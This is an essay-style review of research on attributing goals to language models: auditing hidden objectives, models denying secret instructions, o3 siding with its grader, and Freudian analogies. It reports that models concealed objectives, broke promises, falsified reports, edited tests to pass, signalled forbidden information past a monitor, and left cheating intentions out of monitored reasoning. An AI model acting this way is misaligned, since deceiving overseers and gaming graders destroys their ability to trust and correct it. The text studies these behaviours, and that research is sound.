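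Newer models may reveal even less of their reasoning in their text. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Reading the states from outside

Outsiders can now translate some of this activity into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models as a pair. The first turns a pattern of activations into a short text, and the second tries to reconstruct the pattern from that text alone. They score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

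FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here *h* is the original pattern, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average pattern. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A good score does not guarantee that the text is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that researchers validate these tools with the same measure they train them to improve. The two models could, in principle, pass information in wording that means something else to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reduce this danger by starting both models on ordinary summaries and penalising them for drifting too far.

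They also tested whether what the texts describe influences the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, and the tool's text indicated that the model planned to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in this text to a mouse, converted the edited text back into activations, and used the difference to alter the model's state. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

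The tool's explanations also contain false claims. For example, an explanation of a passage about a dynasty may mention a king who does not appear in the passage. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, these false claims usually get the theme right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring words. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of false claims does not fall with further training.

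Activation oracles, a related kind of tool, answer specific questions about a model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found that these tools matched or beat the best existing methods in tests that involved auditing models. But *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that the confidence an oracle expresses is a poor guide to whether it is right. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that tools for translating activity into text were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

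An investigator who reads that a model suspects a test therefore has a plausible interpretation, much like an analyst's, but no way to check it against the model's actual belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could show only that the tool reported such suspicions more often in test conversations than in real ones, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. They had a better check when an early version of Opus 4.6 unexpectedly answered an English message in Russian. The tool indicated that the model had been representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

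## Attributing goals to language models against their own account

A tool that translates a model's activations may point to an aim that the model denies having. Investigators then have to decide whether to trust the tool or the denial, usually without any way to check. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues created a case with a known answer. They trained a model to pursue an aim without disclosing it, then set up a game in which investigators tried to identify the aim. A psychoanalyst or spouse who attributes an unconscious intention to someone never has a known answer to check against.

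### A hidden aim with a known answer

Marks and colleagues trained their model to exploit systematic mistakes in reward models, which are programs that score another model's answers during training. Suppose a reward model gives too many points to answers that end with a proverb. A model that aims for high scores will add proverbs even if its users dislike them. If it learns that proverbs no longer score well, it will stop, whereas a model that merely has a habit of adding them will carry on.

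*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes tests on an open copy of this model. Researchers built the copy from Llama 3.3 70B using invented documents, examples of the behaviour they wanted, and a method that discouraged the model from disclosing its aim. The copy had 52 behaviours that served one purpose. The researchers then attached an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe what it has learned. Over 100 general questions, the model's answers disclosed 16 of the 52 behaviours, including one that nobody had trained directly, but it never described itself as trying to get high scores.

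In the same way, a man might admit that he wrote down the wrong weekend and missed three trains, but never say that he was avoiding his brother. He might not know that he was, or he might not have been avoiding him at all. The adapter had learned from models with a single behaviour each, so it may have been bad at revealing an aim behind many behaviours. Or the model may have had 52 habits and no aim. The behaviour nobody trained is slight evidence of an aim, because the model had extended the pattern to a new case, but habits also spread to similar cases.

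*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested AI investigators on the same game. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a larger test from 56 models. Each model had one of 14 behaviours that it would not readily admit to, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country. An AI investigator questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. When the investigator could only hold ordinary conversations, it made at least one correct guess in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best additional tool, which had the model continue many pieces of plain text outside any conversation, raised this to 58 percent. Tools for reading the model's activations helped with some models but did worse overall.

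The investigator often identified flattery and self-promotion without any confession, because it saw the models flatter people and promote themselves. A loyalty that affects only conversations about certain countries is harder to notice.

### Whether the model conceals the aim or cannot report it

If a model denies an aim that its behaviour suggests, it may be concealing the aim, be unable to access it, or have only a trained tendency and no aim. Evidence of concealment does not settle whether the model has an aim, because a model can also conceal a trained tendency, just as a person can hide a nail-biting habit.

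Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often confessed readily at first. The researchers therefore had a program coax out confessions, rewrote the replies so that they revealed nothing, and trained the models on the rewritten replies. Confessions became much rarer. The early confessions suggest that the models had some access to their behaviours. The later training might have taught the models to conceal behaviours they could still report, or it might have broken whatever connected the behaviours with reports of them.

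One way to find out whether a model is hiding something is to have it write the *user's* next message instead of its own. Marks and colleagues introduced this method because a model may have learned to hide information only when it speaks as the assistant. If the model reveals the information when writing as the user, it still has that information. With an improved version of the method, the investigator in *AuditBench* succeeded 53.2 percent of the time, but this figure includes correct guesses based on a model displaying the behaviour rather than describing it.

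*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) describes a clearer case of concealment. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a task, such as booking flights for visitors to a conference, and a second objective, such as booking only with American Airlines although it cost far more. They told the model to keep the second objective confidential, and when they asked about it, the model denied having one.

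They then trained a copy on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and truthfully said whether the answer was right. These exchanges never mentioned secret objectives, but the retrained model confessed to its secret objectives almost every time. The researchers scored their questioning from 0 to 1, based on how many secret objectives it revealed and how many of the confessions were genuine. The score rose from 0 to 0.98. Models without a secret objective confessed to one at most 1 percent of the time.

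Training on school questions could not have taught the model about American Airlines, so it must already have had the information and withheld it. This is unsurprising, since the objective was in its instructions. An aim that exists only in a model's weights is different, because the model has never read a description of it. Li and colleagues also note that the confessions described what the model had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. Such confessions are closer to an employee's report of his orders than to an avowal. The retrained model still completed its secret objectives about as often as before, although nobody had asked it to reconsider them.

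Distinguishing an aim from a tendency can be just as hard. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model that summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have been planning to mislead the monitor or have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about those applicants. Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely, because the training was so narrow.

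Suppose the model learned, without further training, that the monitor now also penalised harsh wording. If it then began to signal nationality in another way, such as by the order in which it listed an applicant's debts, that would be evidence of an aim. The table lists this test and three others, with the results each explanation predicts.

| What the investigator does | The model conceals an aim | The model has an aim it cannot report | The model has only a tendency |
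|---|---|---|---|
| Trains it to be candid about unrelated matters | It admits the aim | It still does not report the aim | It may admit the habit, but no aim behind it |
| Lets it learn that a different action now serves the aim | It changes what it does | It changes what it does | It carries on as before |
| Varies what would happen if it confessed | It denies the aim more when confession would cost it more | Its answers stay the same | Its answers stay the same |
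| Alters an internal representation of the outcome | Both its conduct and its cover story change | Its conduct changes | There is no such representation to alter |

These expectations are uncertain. For example, candour training might fail on a very determined liar, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) inferred models' aims from how their behaviour changed with their beliefs. They tested whether training teaches models to seek high marks from their grader, the automatic process that scores their answers. A model that aims to help its users and a model that aims for high marks will write the same code as long as the grader rewards helpful code. Their behaviour will differ only if they believe that the grader rewards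 something other than what the users want.

The researchers trained the belief about the grader's preferences into the model with thousands of invented documents, such as style guides, news articles and transcripts of company meetings. The documents described what somebody preferred but never how an AI behaved, so the model had no AI behavior to imitate. If the researchers had stated the preferences in the prompt, the model might have disbelieved the prompt or suspected a test. In one trial, a model that read about a conflict between the grader's preference and that of OpenAI's leadership called the grader's preference a trap and sided with the leadership.

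Describing one party's preference was not enough. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read documents saying that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership must agree with EU law. So the researchers trained two copies of each model on opposite stories. In one story, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and the users preferred single ones. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The measure compares how often the two copies behave in a given way:

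gap = ln[ *p* / (1 − *p*) ] − ln[ *q* / (1 − *q*) ]

Here *p* is how often the model uses double quotation marks when it believes the grader prefers them, and *q* is how often it uses them when it believes the grader prefers single ones and the users prefer double. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The logarithms account for how little a behavior can increase when the model already does it 98 percent of the time.

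The researchers first tested the method on three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties, though the increase was clear in some sets and doubtful in others. The versions differed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

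In the most striking test, which concerned honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. One set of documents said the grader rewarded completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set said the reverse. An early version of o3 broke its promise 40 percent of the time after the first set and 24 percent after the second. A late version broke it 87 and 9 percent of the time, respectively. By the formula above, the gap grew from about 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one. The late version also falsified reports more readily than the early one when it believed the grader would reward this.

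If the model had a habit of breaking promises, both copies would have broken them at similar rates. The late version instead changed its behavior according to what it believed would earn a reward, as a system whose goal was high marks would.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them on coding tasks. On short programming tasks, one model's average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after it. The other's went from 2 to 15. The documents did not mention cheating, so the models seem to have learned something broader than the habit of editing tests.

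One weakness of the method is that training on the documents produces a slightly different model, which may have changed in other ways. The evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from only one run. The measure also cannot show whether high marks are a model's final goal or a means of avoiding retraining.

The researchers also did not test whether o3 would admit to seeking reward. The aim was often fairly open, because the model wrote about graders in its reasoning. In separate tests, two versions of o3 did this in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent, so they took some of these actions without stating the reason. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 increasingly represented its grader internally without mentioning it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed this representation, the model's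 behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This is closer to an unstated aim that guides conduct, though the model might have been able to report the aim if asked.

### Whether the findings justify mental language

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn that researchers too readily describe models as wanting, knowing and pretending. They compare research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of aims that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Trainers were delighted when a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded everything another chimpanzee, Nim, signed, and found that Nim's trainers had been unconsciously prompting him. Researchers had collected impressive anecdotes without asking how often such signs would occur by chance.

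Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in research on AI. In one study, models distinguished transcripts of safety tests from transcripts of ordinary use, and the researchers concluded that models often "know" when someone is testing them. But a model can sort transcripts without knowing anything about its own situation, just as a program that distinguishes indoor from outdoor photographs need not know whether its own computer is indoors. In another study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and they did, which may show only that models follow instructions.

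They also think that alarming stories can make ordinary behaviour seem sinister. A model told both to finish its work no matter what and to shut itself down may waver between the two instructions. It might waver in the same way if someone told it to recommend one dessert and then mentioned that another was better, but nobody would consider that dangerous.

This criticism applies to the American Airlines experiment if someone presents it as evidence that models form secret aims, because the researchers supplied both the aim and the secrecy. Li and colleagues used it only to test a method of questioning. The criticism applies much less to the o3 experiment, because no document told the model to obey its grader, and the researchers compared opposite conditions and reported how often each result occurred. Their findings justify saying that the late version of o3 had high marks as a goal in the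 weak sense in which a rat has food as a goal, but they don't show that it longed for high marks.

Smith and colleagues raise a different difficulty. When an animal acts, we can usually guess what it wants, because animals need to feed, flee, fight and mate, and then work out what it believes. We have no comparable list of drives for a language model, so we often have to guess its desires and beliefs together. Its beliefs also change with its prompt far more easily than an animal's do. Actions can also show that someone doesn't believe what he says, as when a man says that the shop is shut and then walks there with a shopping bag. A model that only holds conversations takes no such actions, so if it contradicts itself, we have only its two statements to go on.

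Højmark and colleagues reduce these problems by supplying the belief themselves and giving the model a task. A model that uses a tool after promising not to has acted against its word. But Smith and colleagues warn that researchers cannot assume a model believes what they tried to teach it. In the o3 experiment, models sometimes failed to recall the documents during a task. A small gap might therefore mean that the model was not trying to satisfy its grader, or that it had forgotten the grader's criteria.

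### The case for attributing goals

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, Christian List (2025) defends attributing goals to some AI systems, arguing that we should call a system an agent if we have good explanatory reasons to do so. He thinks a good explanation in terms of goals is evidence that the system really has them, just as the success of explanations in terms of gravity is evidence of gravity. This differs from Dennett's view, on some readings, that being an agent just *is* being easy to explain in terms of goals.

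List argues that we can attribute goals to a language model even if it is only an algorithm, since people are also made of parts that want nothing, and we still explain why someone voted by citing what they wanted. On his account, a state such as a goal causes an action if the system would not have acted that way without the state, and would have acted that way with it in similar circumstances. Experimenters can therefore test for goals. If two copies of o3 use different quotation marks, it is more informative to say that they learned different things about their grader than to give the billions of numbers in their weights.

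Another objection is that models merely produce statistically likely text. List draws on Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), who reply that accurate beliefs might be very useful for predicting text. A system completing a sentence about the route from Prague to Toronto would benefit from representing where the two cities are. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether a model has beliefs is "largely an empirical matter", and List extends the point to other lasting states of this kind.

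Experiments can settle whether a model has a particular belief or goal only for people who agree on what beliefs and goals are. Ward calls the question contentious, citing Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), and points out that some philosophers identify beliefs with dispositions to act, while others require internal representations. A model might therefore count as having a belief on one theory and not on the other. Ward also notes that a model trained with rewards need not have reward as its goal.

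An intention requires more than a goal. The best candidate for an intention in these experiments comes from a late version of o3, which worked out that the grader would fail it for honesty. It wrote that it would promise never to use the tool and "will then call edit_file", and it did both. This looks like a plan that the model made and then carried out. But Højmark and colleagues picked this transcript as an illustration, and the model had just written the plan down, so the plan was hidden from the supervisor but not from the model.

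### Whose aim it would be

Leavy argued that if something in me willed an action, I am the only candidate for who willed it. With a language model, there are at least three candidates. One is the network, the set of weights that takes part in many conversations at once. Another is the character it plays, usually a helpful assistant. The third is a single conversation, with its own instructions and history.

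The network aimed to book with American Airlines only because of the instructions in that conversation. In *AuditBench*, the behaviours belonged at least partly to a character, "PRISM-4", a fictional model from a fictional company. The researchers trained each network to play PRISM-4 and told it that it was PRISM-4 when they tested it. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model with an actor, who may convincingly play a dictator without wanting to lock anyone up. An audit that reveals PRISM-4's secret loyalty may therefore be poor evidence of what the same network would do in another role.

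But a model does not always treat its roles as fiction. Smith and colleagues discuss a prompt that cast Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent who has to conceal a security breach from the President. Gemini replied with stage directions about its own posture. Models in such roles almost always became Gemini again when the researchers told them they could stop. But when a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to persuade it otherwise. Smith and colleagues suspect that the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself. Such a model will answer as Qwen even when asked what it really wants.

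List says that agency belongs to the AI system as a whole and not to the computer it runs on, just as we attribute choices to a person and not to a brain. This rules out the hardware as the agent, but it does not help us choose between the network and the character, since neither is hardware.

To find out whether an aim belongs to the conversation, the character or the network, an investigator could keep the network fixed and change the instructions and the role. If the aim disappears when the instructions change, it belonged to the conversation. If it survives new instructions but disappears when the model plays somebody else, it belonged to the character. If it appears in every role, there is a good case for attributing it to the network. The grader-following of o3 appeared in many tasks whose instructions did not ask for it, so it did not belong to one conversation. But in the transcript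 about the broken promise, the model reasoned as ChatGPT, so the aim could belong to a character that o3 adopts without being asked. This distinction matters less the more often a model plays the character, just as the friends of an actor who played a miser at every performance, at home and at the bank would eventually stop saying that it was only a part.

### Freud's terms applied to language models

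In *The Algorithmic Unconscious*, Boisnard (2026) uses Freud's word "unconscious" for the technical structures that shape a model's output but that neither the model nor its users can examine. The main example is how models split text into pieces before processing it. Boisnard found that Arabic sentences take between 1.6 and nearly 4 times as many pieces as their English equivalents, depending on the system. This makes Arabic more expensive to process and leaves less room for the rest of a conversation. Boisnard also argues that models treat Moroccan and other North African dialects as faulty versions of standard Arabic.

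These biases are real, and it is useful to point out that nobody had to intend them. But they are unconscious only in the way that early edge processing in human vision is. Boisnard says that the term is not a psychological metaphor and that the dialects disappear "without any intention to erase". The theory therefore concerns opacity, not repression. A repressed wish should become easier to reach as the motive for repressing it weakens. But a model cannot observe how it splits up text simply because it has no means of doing so, and no change in its goals would provide one.

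Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, borrow Freud's later model of the mind, in which the id contains a person's drives, the superego contains moral demands absorbed from others, and the ego mediates between them and reality. They compare the superego with the training that makes models helpful, honest and harmless. They compare the id with human desires, including violent ones, that reach a model through the texts it learns from, and with subgoals that capable systems may adopt whatever their main goal is, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. They offer this as an analogy between functions and do not claim that models have such mental states.

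The analogy partly fits the superego, since models acquire their norms through other people's approval and disapproval and may conform to them without understanding them. It also makes it less surprising that a well-behaved model can sometimes produce something vicious, if training has hidden a tendency without removing it.

The id fits less well. A model trained on a great deal of hate speech can write it, but this ability is not a wish to do so, any more than a novelist's knowledge of poisons is a wish to poison someone. Self-preservation as a subgoal is also unlike a drive. A system that avoids being switched off so that it can finish its work is choosing a means to an end based on the facts, which Freud assigned to the ego.

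Training a model not to confess looks more like repression, because something in the model then keeps a particular subject out of its replies. But repression hides a wish from the person who has it, and here the subject is being kept from whoever is asking. The motive for hiding it also belonged to the researchers. A model that admits a secret objective after learning to be candid about school questions has apparently been keeping a secret, which even a person who knows their own mind perfectly can do.

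To find repression in a model, one would need evidence that it kept a state out of its own reasoning because of what the state was about. Training might produce something similar. Summerfield and colleagues describe research suggesting that when developers monitor a model's written reasoning to prevent cheating, the model can learn to leave its intention to cheat out of that reasoning, which is where it works things out, because such thoughts have led to penalties. This resembles a patient whose attention moves away sooner each time he begins to think about his father's death. But the patient turns away because the thought makes him anxious, whereas a penalty changes a model's weights after the event and can do so whether or not anything bothered the model.
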